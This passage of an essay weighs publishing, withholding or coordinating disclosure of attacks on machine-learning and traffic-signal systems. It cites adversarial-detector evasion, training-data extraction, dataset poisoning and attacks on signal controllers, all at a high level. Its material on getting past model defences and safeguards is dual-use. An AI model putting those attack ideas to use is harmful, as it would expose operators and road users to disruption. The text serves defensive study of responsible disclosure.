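where x′ is the altered image and h_i is the score from the detector for class i. This could raise the horse detector's score while the classifier's label was "dog", in which case the system would still reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class t, made the classifier output t, and then maximised h_t(x′). They did this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of genuine images by mistake, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

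Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to survive, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The designers had made a small mistake in stating the attacker's goal, and nobody noticed until someone tried to break the system. Traffic models could have the same problem. It would be sensible for someone other than Liu and colleagues to try to break their adversarially trained model before a city relies on one like it. In several of the thirteen cases, designers combined adversarial training with a defence of their own, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

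A published attack is only a limited test, however. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a designer can always build a weak defence that stops one known attack. In traffic control, for example, planning further ahead protected I-SIG against the late vehicle but not against false queues. Engineers therefore learn more from an account of how researchers found an attack, including what failed. Tramèr and colleagues provided this for each defence and released their code. An attacker targeting a different system would also want such an account.

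The need to attack a system also doesn't settle whether to publish the result, because a vendor could hire a team to break its controller and keep the report private. It could also automate some of the work. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that defenders of language models can't search automatically for strong attacks, partly because a "harmful" answer is hard to define formally. In traffic control, the goal is easier to define because delay and forecast error are already numbers, and the Purdue team trained a program to increase delay. But automated search still has limits. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that a leading automated tool had only partly defeated.

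We think the strongest argument for publishing attacks is that it provides an outside check on the vendor. A company that pays for a private test can ignore a bad result or describe it generously to buyers, and its competitors may make the same mistake.

### Whether publicity moves agencies

Carlini's essay contains more examples of private warnings that worked than of warnings that failed. OpenAI fixed the model-copying flaw after he reported it. He and his colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses and replace images that other people were using to train models. The owners of the affected datasets added checks before he published.

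Carlini intended to publish in each of these cases, so they don't show that private disclosure alone was enough. A company that knows a paper is coming has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. When he found a separate attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, he gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

His least successful attempt involved a government. By June 2024, he had known for months about a flaw in Malaysia's passport and immigration system but could not find anyone to tell. He withheld the details, but mentioned the flaw in the essay and asked whether any reader had a contact. This let him use publicity to look for the right official without helping attackers much.

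Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors were recommending ciphers for wartime use that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he denied that exposing this made him a bad citizen. But by his own account the ministry was already considering replacing its code book, so his article is not evidence that publicity prompted it to reconsider.

None of these examples involves a traffic agency. A newspaper story about a vulnerable junction might plausibly get a quicker response than an email to a signals department. However, the department might already want to act but lack the money. The claim that publicity speeds up a response has the least support of any here, though it may matter most to a researcher whose warning has gone unanswered.

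### When a city already depends on the system

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in their impact statement that research like theirs "must be careful to do more good than harm". They told the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing, and twelve of the teams confirmed the results. They did not believe any system in use relied on these defences. They accepted that someone might apply their methods to a real system, but firmly believed that the help to designers "significantly outweighs" the help to attackers.

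That was a reasonable judgement for those defences, though it was made without trying to measure the benefits or the harms. Breaking a defence that nobody relied on exposed nobody directly. Publishing an attack on a signal system in use is different because it puts people at risk on the day of publication, while the benefits come later.

Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of an attack each month and would take 24 months to fix the weakness if nobody published it. It can expect 0.24 attacks in that time. Now suppose that publication triples the monthly chance to 3% but also gets the weakness fixed in six months. The expected number falls to 0.18, so the city is safer. If the repair still takes twelve months, the number rises to 0.36. In general, if publication multiplies the risk by k and shortens the repair from T months to T′, it makes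 the city safer only when

k × T′ < T.

For some traffic systems, publishing an attack may not speed up the repair much. Making the I-SIG signal-control system plan further ahead would protect it only once nearly all vehicles broadcast their positions, which could take decades. Checking vehicles' reports against data from other sensors might be a quicker fix.

The easier a flaw is to fix, the more Carlini favours giving the owner time before publication. If nobody can fix it, he favours publishing at once, so that fewer people come to rely on the broken system. He recalls that when he began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, hardly anyone was using them, and he felt free to publish after notifying the designers. He says he is "considerably more careful" now that models are everywhere.

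Carlini applied the second rule to Glaze, a tool that alters artists' images to make them less useful for training AI models. Glaze came from the group of Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who had criticised Carlini's motives. Carlini and his co-authors showed the group a draft but did not wait for a fix. He argued that artists could not update images they had already released, and that anyone could save those images and wait for an attack, so each day of delay would expose more work.

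A false traffic reading does its damage when it arrives, and old readings are of no use to the attacker once the operator fixes the weakness. An artist who learns that Glaze has failed can also stop posting images, whereas a driver can't choose which controller runs a junction and depends on the operator to go back to a fixed plan. By Carlini's own reasoning, a researcher who finds a repairable flaw in a working signal system should therefore usually give the operator time to fix it before publishing.

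His reasons for staying silent at Berkeley apply only partly to traffic control. Students had to use the enrolment system, much as drivers have to use the lights. But he also thought that no other university would adopt such an old system, so there was nobody else to warn. Other cities may well be considering the same signal controller, and they would benefit from knowing its weaknesses before they buy it. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for reinforcement-learning controllers, which few cities use now but many may be offered later.

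## The case for withholding attacks or limiting what is published

Researchers can publish an attack later but can't take it back once it is public, which is a reason for caution when the system already runs a city's traffic lights. Publication also helps most when defenders can respond quickly, and signal networks are slow to change. In more careful versions of this position, researchers work out which parts of an attack defenders need and publish only those.

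### What each side gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They consider only security, not the other benefits of open science, so a paper that helps attackers on balance might still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what an attacker would know without the publication, since he might find the weakness himself or learn of it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes add that a rival group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because everyone in a field could use it at once. They suggest that a researcher ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

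The attacker must also be able to use what he reads. In the signal studies he usually lacks access, since a paper that explains only which false reports to send doesn't give him a credential that the junction will accept. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the hardest piece of a puzzle to discover is the most hazardous to publish. By that standard, a way to obtain credentials deserves more caution than a better way to choose false reports.

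Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". A foreign intelligence service may not need the paper, and most vandals couldn't use it, but a competent extortionist might fall in between. Lewis and colleagues add that publishing even an easily found weakness is risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them would never have found it. Drivers who want a quicker journey would fit this description if someone sold them a suitable device.

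For defenders, the framework also covers how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws are an easy case. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher who published it wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

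Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed the same norm without checking whether it suited their field. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, critics replied with arguments from software security. Two master's students rebuilt a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. The borrowing continues in Le Mercier and colleagues' 2026 ethics statement, which contrasts publication with "obscurity", as software researchers have done for decades.

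Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. A later report, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), largely accepts this conclusion but also calls it tentative. The conclusion doesn't apply directly to traffic control. In Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, such as a cloned voice that impersonates a chief executive, the attacker uses AI as a tool to exploit social habits, which they argue are hard to change. In an attack on a signal controller, the AI system is the target and engineers can alter it, so the case for withholding depends on how hard signals are to repair.

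### How slowly a repair spreads

The United States had an estimated 327,860 traffic signals in 2018, according to the *2019 Traffic Signal Benchmarking and State of the Practice Report* (2019). The state, county and local agencies that run them spend about $1.23 billion a year on operation and maintenance, or roughly $3,750 per signal. That money has to cover all the routine work before any of it can go toward checking for false vehicle reports.

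*Life Span Prediction of Traffic Signal Controllers* puts the average life of a controller at 12 years. If the controllers' ages are evenly spread, agencies replace about one in twelve each year. A year after publication, a weakness that only new equipment can fix would then remain at more than nine in ten junctions. Some equipment lasts much longer. *Traffic signals*, a fact sheet from Connecticut's transport department (CTDOT), reports that 45.8% of the state's signals are older than their expected life of 25 years. Only 966 of the state's 2,560 conventional signals belong to computerised systems, so a technician would presumably have to visit the others' cabinets even to change the software.

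By the calculation in the case for publishing, publication makes a city safer only if k × T′ < T, where k is the factor by which publication raises the risk, and T and T′ are the repair times without and with publication. If a repair has to wait for new equipment, as with a flaw in Dutch traffic lights, publication may hardly shorten the wait. T′ then nearly equals T, and almost any increase in risk leaves the city worse off. This is the strongest argument for withholding when the equipment is already on the street.

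Slow replacement of traffic controllers is a reason to withhold attacks, but it doesn't apply to every weakness. An operator can switch off a suspect data feed or go back to a fixed signal plan long before the controller wears out. Slow replacement also gives criminals years to find the flaw themselves, so withholding it protects a junction less as time passes.

Small agencies are probably the least able to use a published attack to improve their defences. NTOC's *2012 National Traffic Signal Report Card* gave state and metropolitan agencies with more than 150 signals a C, compared with a national grade of D+. These grades are old and concern management in general, but security follows a similar pattern among public transport operators. METRO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that security assessments, written policies and staff training are far less common at smaller operators. At a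 meeting of US road agencies described in NOCoE's *Cybersecurity for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026), many said that the split between their computing and field-equipment staff made it unclear even who owned roadside devices.

Operators can take many useful precautions without knowing the attack. USDOT's *ITS Cybersecurity (2025 Update)* recommends patching, access control and a full inventory of devices. It reports that organisations using a federal scanning service typically cut their risk and exposure by 40% in a year, though that figure isn't specific to traffic signals.

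The people at risk also have little say. Software researchers often defend disclosure by arguing that it lets users decide whether to keep using a product. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this doesn't empower people who have no good options. Drivers and ambulance patients are in that position, and none of them agreed to bear the risk of publication.

### The idea, the method and the code

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His catalogue includes harm to third parties who depend on an information system that fails, as road users depend on traffic control. He also classifies hazards by the form the information takes. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details, a data hazard from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal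 pathogen, and an attention hazard from drawing attention to something already public.

The idea in the I-SIG study is that one parked vehicle can hold up a whole junction. The method calculates which false message would do the most damage, and the code runs this calculation. The code is closest to what Bostrom calls a data hazard, while the method lies somewhere between an idea hazard and a data hazard.

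Shevlane and Dafoe argue that each part of a publication helps different people. An original insight helps skilled attackers who could almost have found it themselves. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Releasing a trained model probably matters less for traffic signals than for language models, since training an attacking program against a small simulated junction should be cheap.

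The attention a paper draws to an attack is the hardest part of publication to control. Someone who wants to disrupt a city has many options, and a paper that identifies an especially damaging one saves them the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of attacks on AI models, that their material is already public and that a clear map helps defenders more than it helps adversaries who are willing to read dozens of papers anyway. They still leave out attack code and harmful prompts. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to known work can add to the risk, but so can clumsy attempts to suppress it. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, helped make it a bestseller. Attackers can also learn what to look for from a public row over a finished paper, so Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider these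 hazards before starting the work.

### Keeping back the code

The mildest form of restraint is to publish the method without a working program. The usual objection is that skilled attackers can rebuild the program, while honest researchers lose the chance to check it. Withholding code is also evidently not always a sign of care. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 27 of 54 papers withheld their code or prompts. Only 7 of those 27 offered defenders any countermeasure, even a generic one. The 27 were also less likely than the other papers to mention the potential for misuse (44% against 70%).

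But a researcher can withhold the attack program and still explain the defence, and others can still check some of the work. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to security software, describes a plan to release a harmless version that leaves out the dangerous parts, so that changing the settings cannot restore them. The researchers measured the strength of the real version against commercial detection products. A traffic researcher could similarly release the simulated junction and the scoring method, but nothing that produces messages a real junction would accept.

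A licence is a weaker safeguard than withholding the code. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks detectors of malicious Android apps, comes with public code under a licence that forbids harmful uses. The licence might restrain a company with a legal department, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal.

### Stating the effect without the method

A researcher can also say how much damage an attack does and what access it needs while keeping the method secret. Google did this in March 2026 with an attack on the cryptography that protects many digital currencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, reported that a future quantum computer would need about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated to carry out the attack. They withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they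 have it without revealing it. Defenders already knew the remedy, a change to newer cryptography, and mainly needed to know how urgent it was. Traffic operators may be in a similar position, since checking vehicle reports against other sensors is sensible whatever false reports an attacker sends.

The design stayed secret for two months, until a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, worked out a similar one from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He adds that a violent criminal can learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

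Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of a result better than Google's, which it had not achieved. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but outsiders had been relying on a check that would accept a false proof.

A more worrying example of a partial account that others couldn't check comes from biology. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues say that this severely limited how many groups could work on countermeasures. When other laboratories obtained the strain, they found that existing antitoxins did work. The alarm had some basis, though, because *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that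 the antitoxins were 20 to more than 500 times less efficient against the new toxin than against the reference toxins.

The same difficulty would arise with traffic. If a paper reported only how much delay an attack caused, readers couldn't tell whether its simulator had let fake vehicles block real ones, the flaw that Irfan and colleagues criticised. An engineer who knew only that one vehicle could jam I-SIG also couldn't choose a repair, because I-SIG has two weaknesses that need different repairs.

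An independent laboratory could rerun the attack privately and confirm the figure, and researchers could give the method to the developer but not the public. The public statement still has to be convincing enough to prompt action. In the invented city, silence meant 0.24 expected attacks, and full publication with a twelve-month repair meant 0.36. If stating only the effect raises the monthly risk to 1.5% instead of 3%, and the repair still takes twelve months, the expected number falls to 0.18. If nobody believes the statement and the repair takes the original 24 months, the expected number is 0.36, the same as with full publication.

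### Delay and vetted access

Researchers can also publish everything later, or share it sooner with selected people. Grover's developers did both with their language model, which they built to generate fake news so that others could study the threat. For several months other researchers could request the largest version by email, and then the developers released it to everyone.

Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time to protect the system. A month may be enough for a software patch, but a researcher who waits for every old controller to wear out is in practice deciding not to publish. A more workable rule would delay publication until a particular step is complete, such as a software update or a new check on incoming data.

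Vetting requires someone to decide who may see the withheld material. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how commercial chatbots' safeguards weaken over long conversations, withholds its successful prompts but invites researchers to request them from the author. The author alone then judges who is genuine, and may favour well-known universities over an unknown engineer from a small city. Anyone who receives the material can also leak it. These problems are easier to manage for traffic signals than for chatbots, because road agencies and signal vendors are identifiable organisations with a clear reason to ask, but they can ask only if they know the material exists. The chatbot study's author notified no vendor, on the ground that the general techniques were already public.

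### Who gains from silence

Vendors have an interest in keeping flaws secret, because a company can go on selling a controller if nobody knows about its flaw. A vendor may also try to enforce the secrecy, as the security researcher Andrew Lemon found when he received a legal letter after reporting a flaw in a signal controller. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy.

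This objection is decisive against letting the vendor choose what stays secret, but weaker against withholding only the attack method. A researcher can tell cities most of what they need to know before buying (the product's name, the harm and whether a fix exists) without explaining how to carry out the attack. The vendor loses sales until it repairs the flaw. If the researcher also withholds the product's name, the vendor no longer faces that pressure, and other cities may buy the same controller without knowing about the flaw.

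## The case for telling the operator first

A researcher who finds a flaw in a city's traffic signals can warn the people able to repair it, give them time, and then publish. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. Its supporters argue that it gives defenders time to act before most attackers know about the flaw, and that the prospect of publication discourages the vendor from delaying.

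For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose the publication date, reasoning that publishing before a fix exposes users to attack unnecessarily. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives the vendor a date in its first message and, with rare exceptions, keeps to it even if the vendor hasn't finished the fix.

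### From report to publication

The procedure starts when the researcher tells the vendor what the flaw is and which products have it. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other bodies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for organisations that receive such reports. It advises them to publish a policy that tells researchers what to do. Without a proper channel, a report may go to customer support, where staff can overlook it or disclose it by accident, according to TechInformed's account of the guide.

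The vendor acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and works out which product versions have it. If the flaw is real, the vendor writes a fix, and a careful vendor lets the researcher test it. Then the vendor or a public body issues an advisory, a notice that tells customers how serious the flaw is and what to do about it. It usually includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The researcher publishes the details last.

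A researcher who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes on reports and keeps pressing the vendor. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC both do this. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC staff check each report before accepting it, and may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept a report, they contact the vendor and start planning a public notice.

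CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* adds a step between the fix and the public notice to give users time to apply the fix. For traffic signals, this step may well take the longest, since a technician may have to visit each cabinet.

ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for the vendor's side of the procedure. It gives requirements and recommendations for receiving reports and telling users about fixes, with sample policies and messages (ISO, 2018). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps. ISO/IEC 29147 is for vendors who choose to practise disclosure, so a city can't assume that its supplier follows it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

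### How long the vendor gets

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days, whether or not a fix exists by then. CISA and Project Zero have different rules.

| Body | Usual period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious; longer if the repair requires a change to a standard or a core part of an operating system |
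| CISA | No fixed period, but possibly as little as 45 days if the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree a reasonable timetable | Possible effect on critical infrastructure or public health; whether a fix exists; whether the flaw is already public or in use by attackers |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days to fix the flaw, then 30 days before the details appear if the fix was on time | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is imminent; 7 days in total if attackers are using the flaw |

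CERT/CC is inconsistent about when the 45 days begin. Its policy counts from the initial report, but its advice to vendors counts from its first attempt to contact them. The difference matters if CERT/CC takes several weeks to pass on the report.

CERT/CC thinks its 45-day disclosure deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also opposes keeping a flaw secret until a fix exists. Researchers who see no prospect of publication often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act, so a deadline also discourages them from publishing early.

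Google's Project Zero has the best figures on how vendors respond. Between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,927 of its reports either led to a fix or passed the 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed the flaw within 90 days in 1,629 cases (about 85%) and within a 14-day grace period in another 238. The remaining 60 flaws became public without a fix. Google has extended the deadline only ten times, including to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

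These figures are impressive, but they mostly cover companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which have large security teams and send updates over the internet. A small company that makes signal controllers might do much worse. Google Project Zero also says that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years, but this is weaker evidence because that vendor might have improved without a deadline.

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting. It reasons that a vendor who denies that the flaw is a security problem has no grounds for keeping it secret. This gives vendors a reason to read reports carefully before rejecting them.

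### Faster discovery and earlier notice

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces each report within about a week of making it. It names the vendor and product and gives the dates, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. The maker of a component repairs it, the manufacturer that uses the component adds the repair to its own product, and the user then installs the update. With early notice, the manufacturer knows to expect a repair. A signal controller that contains another company's software would depend on the same kind of chain.

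Google also included Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws, in the trial. Under the trial, Google applies the same terms to flaws found by Big Sleep as to those found by its staff.

The notices carry some risk because announcing a secret can draw people to the problem, as Gidney warned after Google's quantum announcement. CyberScoop's *Project Zero disclosure policy change puts vendors on early notice* reports that Willis described the notices as an alert, not a blueprint for attackers. That is persuasive for an operating system with millions of lines of code, where an attacker learns little from hearing that a flaw exists somewhere. A roadside detector has far less code to search, so the same notice could help an attacker more.

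The trial also gives a rough idea of how many reports a vendor may now receive. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists at least 14 reports the team sent to Apple on 25 August 2026, all about software that decodes images. The list doesn't show which flaws an AI system found. On 3 November 2026, six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, the oldest of them from March. Five of the six concerned Android and Pixel products, so even Google doesn't always meet the deadlines it sets for other companies.

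AI could justify either a longer or a shorter deadline. A vendor with 14 reports to check needs more time than a vendor with one, but Lawfare notes that AI also helps people write working attacks faster, which leaves defenders less time. Lawfare concludes that mistrust now does more harm, because a researcher who spends weeks consulting a lawyer delays the repair. As a remedy, the 2026 guide recommends, according to CPO Magazine, that organisations promise not to invoke hacking laws against good-faith researchers and say in advance how long they want a flaw kept secret.

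Buyers can encourage these habits too. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, suggests that members check how a supplier handles vulnerability reports before buying from it. A city could do the same when choosing signal controllers.

### Wireless detectors that believed what they received

Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive studied wireless vehicle detectors made by the American company Sensys Networks. The detectors send their readings by radio to a roadside access point, and signal systems use the readings to adjust their timing. The messages weren't encrypted, so an attacker within range could alter the traffic data. The detectors also accepted new software without properly checking where it came from, so an attacker could disable them. These weaknesses were in the detectors and their radio link, and no trained model was involved.

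IOActive's *Hacking US (and UK, Australia, France, etc.) Traffic Control Systems* (2014) is Cerrudo's own account. The vendor's documents indicated that customers had installed more than 50,000 devices, mostly in the US. Cerrudo said that $100 of equipment was enough for an attack, and that he had tested one from a drone more than 650 feet up. He suspected the vendor had given him wrong information, so he visited Seattle, New York and Washington to run what he called passive tests and find out whether devices on the street had the same flaws.

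He had sent his report on 31 July 2013 to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, which contacted Sensys in September. ICS-CERT told him that Sensys did not consider the flaws critical or even important. The company said that one flaw was a deliberate design choice and that its customers, state and city governments, wanted the devices that way. It said another was already fixed in newer devices, but a city would have to replace its old ones to benefit. It also argued that the detectors needed no security because they didn't control traffic lights.

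The last argument is weak, since false readings can change the timing of a light that relies on them. Cerrudo tried several times to persuade the company and ICS-CERT, then gave up and went public on 30 April 2014, nine months after his report. His post left out the vendor's name and the technical details, which he saved for a conference in May. Dark Reading's *Researcher Finds Potholes In Vehicle Traffic Control Systems* (2014) reported that he showed his work at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August. The company still hadn't released a fix by then.

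Sensys then issued a statement, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Vendor Fixes Vulnerabilities in Wireless Traffic Sensors*. The company denied that anyone had "hacked" its systems and said that false detector data couldn't produce conflicting greens, which is correct for the usual design of a signal cabinet. A few weeks later, it released what it called "anti-vandalism enhancements", which added encryption and authentication. They were free, and cities could install them wirelessly without replacing hardware.

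ICS-CERT's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014) describes the same updates as fixes for Cerrudo's flaws. The original advisory came out on 4 September 2014, 400 days after his report and 127 days after his public post. A later update covered an older model of access point.

The two sides never agreed on how serious the flaws were. Cerrudo wrote that almost anyone could cause a traffic mess, while ICS-CERT thought an attack would require great skill and have a limited effect on an intersection. ICS-CERT rated the two flaws 6.5 and 4.3 out of 10 and noted that signals might fall back to fixed timing if a detector stopped working. Cerrudo may have been thinking of people who use an attack that an expert has already built, while ICS-CERT was thinking of the expert who builds it. Neither published a measurement of delay, so it is hard to say who was closer to the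 truth.

The sequence of events suggests that publicity worked. For seven months after ICS-CERT contacted it, the company dismissed the report or recommended new hardware. Within about four months of the public post, it had software fixes. This is better evidence for publicity than anything in Carlini's essay, because it involves a traffic vendor that had resisted a private warning. But it is only one case, and the company may have started work on the fixes before the post.

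A deadline could have made the dispute public sooner. A 45-day deadline starting from Cerrudo's report would have expired on 14 September 2013, possibly before Sensys had heard of the flaws. If the 45 days had started when the company was first contacted, they would have ended in October or November, and the public would still have learned of the flaws more than five months before Cerrudo's post.

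The procedure also seems to have ended without an independent check of the fixes. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Traffic Light Sensor Advisory* (2014) found no indication that Cerrudo had been able to test whether they worked. Cities had to rely on assurances from a company that had denied the problem for a year.

### A letter from the lawyers

In 2024, Andrew Lemon of the security company Red Threat found that an Intelight signal controller let people change its settings without logging in. He and his team found about 30 of these controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechSpot, which drew on his posts and a TechCrunch interview with him. An attacker couldn't turn every light green, but he could give one road three minutes and the other three seconds. He could change the timing directly, without having to send false vehicle reports like the attacker in the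 I-SIG study.

By then Q-Free owned Intelight and had a section on its contact page for reporting flaws. In *Give Me the Green Light Part 1*, Lemon writes that he emailed a report and expected an engineer to reply, perhaps to tell him that the product was obsolete. Ten days later he received a long letter from the company's general counsel.

The letter claimed that examining the device might have broken anti-hacking laws. It also warned that publishing the details could encourage attacks on infrastructure and make Red Threat liable for them. Lemon posted a redacted copy of the letter on LinkedIn and, without the vendor's help, obtained a CVE number for the flaw through MITRE, the non-profit that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

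Q-Free's worry about attacks was reasonable, and people who favour withholding would share it. But the same worry should have made the company want to know how the flaw works and which customers it affects, and Lemon says the company asked him nothing. A researcher with less confidence or money might have dropped the matter, leaving the controllers exposed.

A Q-Free spokesperson later told TechCrunch that the company hadn't made the affected controllers for almost ten years, that some might still be in use, and that customers could ask for guidance. TechSpot mentions no patch. It is unclear how many remain in use, but if controllers last 12 years on average, many of those sold in the final years of production would still have been working in 2024.

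A city can reduce the danger without a patch by taking a controller off the public internet. The flaw remains, but most attackers can no longer reach it. For a product that is no longer sold, warning the cities may therefore be more useful than warning the vendor. However, a researcher who finds an exposed device can't always tell which city owns it, and a coordinator with government contacts is better placed to find out.

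### When the procedure works

A vulnerability report should ideally go to someone who wants it. In 2019 a German city hired a company called ProtectEM to examine its networked traffic systems, and the company found a flaw in a SWARCO signal controller that received the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek reports that SWARCO learned of the flaw in July 2019 and gave customers a patch in April 2020, after which American and German bodies published advisories. Because the city had paid for the search, no one disputed the researchers' right to look.

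Although SWARCO cooperated, the repair took about nine months, three times the 90 days that Project Zero allows. A public warning at 90 days would have come roughly six months before the patch. It might have hurried SWARCO, or it might have shown attackers a way into traffic lights before anyone could fix the flaw.

Coordinators disagree on whether to tell operators about flaws early. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with organisations that use the faulty product, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow down fixes. CERT/CC may warn critical-infrastructure sites before publication if it thinks they are at risk. CERT/CC's approach seems better for traffic signals, because a city can switch a junction to a fixed plan the same afternoon, while a person with a faulty phone can often do little until an update arrives. Warning operators does mean that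 more people will know about the flaw, so it would be sensible to give them the precaution without explaining the attack method.

The procedure also assumes that a repair is possible within a reasonable time. Econolite, another controller maker, could tell its customers to install the latest software after a researcher reported flaws through CISA. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the authorities decided to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030 after a security engineer, Alwin Peppels, found a way to change the signals on demand, according to Risky Biz News' *Dutch government to physically replace tens of thousands of hackable traffic lights*. They could not replace that many within a deadline of 45 or 90 days. At most, they could decide to buy new ones and put some protection in place in the meantime.

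Both sides can abuse the arrangement. A vendor can threaten to sue, as Q-Free did, or use the delay to keep selling a product it knows is faulty. A researcher can exaggerate the danger or publish before the vendor has had a chance to respond. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse recently published several unpatched Windows flaws along with working attack code. According to *Research Threats*, a list maintained by the disclose.io project, Microsoft complained that the researcher had ignored its disclosure process, and it mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and the police. Many security researchers took this as a threat, and Microsoft later said it didn't mean to pursue people solely for legitimate research.

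Trust of this kind may be scarce in traffic engineering. In *An Insider View on Security Vulnerabilities*, Marnell (2026) told a meeting of transport engineers that their industry had "avoided, rather than embraced security". A vendor that has never received a report from a stranger may mistake the first one for an attack or attempted extortion.

### Objections from both sides

People who favour immediate publication object that criminals may already know about a flaw, in which case a secret report hides it only from the city. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in 2000, the security specialist Alan Paller complained to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Supporters of coordinated disclosure can reply that the rules already shorten the wait when there are signs of an attack. This reply is weaker for traffic detectors than for computers because, according to Cerrudo,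 a compromised detector would be very hard to notice.

They also object that warning a hostile vendor gives it time to frighten the researcher into silence, and Lemon's experience supports them. One answer is to report through a coordinator. The platform CISA recommends accepts anonymous reports, although anonymity makes the flaw harder to discuss. But a coordinator doesn't guarantee action. Cerrudo used one from the start, and by his account it passed on the vendor's excuses for months.

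The objection from people who favour withholding is that a deadline eventually publishes the flaw even if the signals are still vulnerable. The invented city from the case for publishing, where publication raised the monthly risk of an attack from 1% to 3%, shows when this matters. If the researcher gives D months' private warning and the repair takes T′ months in all, where T′ is longer than D, the expected number of attacks is

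1% × [D + 3 × (T′ − D)].

With three months' warning and a six-month repair, this comes to 0.12, compared with 0.18 for immediate publication with the same repair time and 0.24 for silence. Immediate publication would match 0.12 only with a four-month repair. If the repair takes twelve months, the figure rises to 0.30 with the warning and 0.36 without it, both worse than silence. Three months' warning therefore helps the city, but publishing is still worse than silence if the repair takes more than ten months, compared with eight months for immediate publication.

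Google Project Zero answers this objection by arguing that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Most of its reports describe only one of the flaws an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without the report. A fix also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

That defence doesn't transfer well to traffic signals, where a deadline that is fairly safe for phones could be dangerous. Project Zero itself observes that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little further work, such as mistakes in a product's design. A controller that lets strangers change its settings without logging in has a flaw of this kind, and Q-Free's customers had no reason to expect a quick fix.

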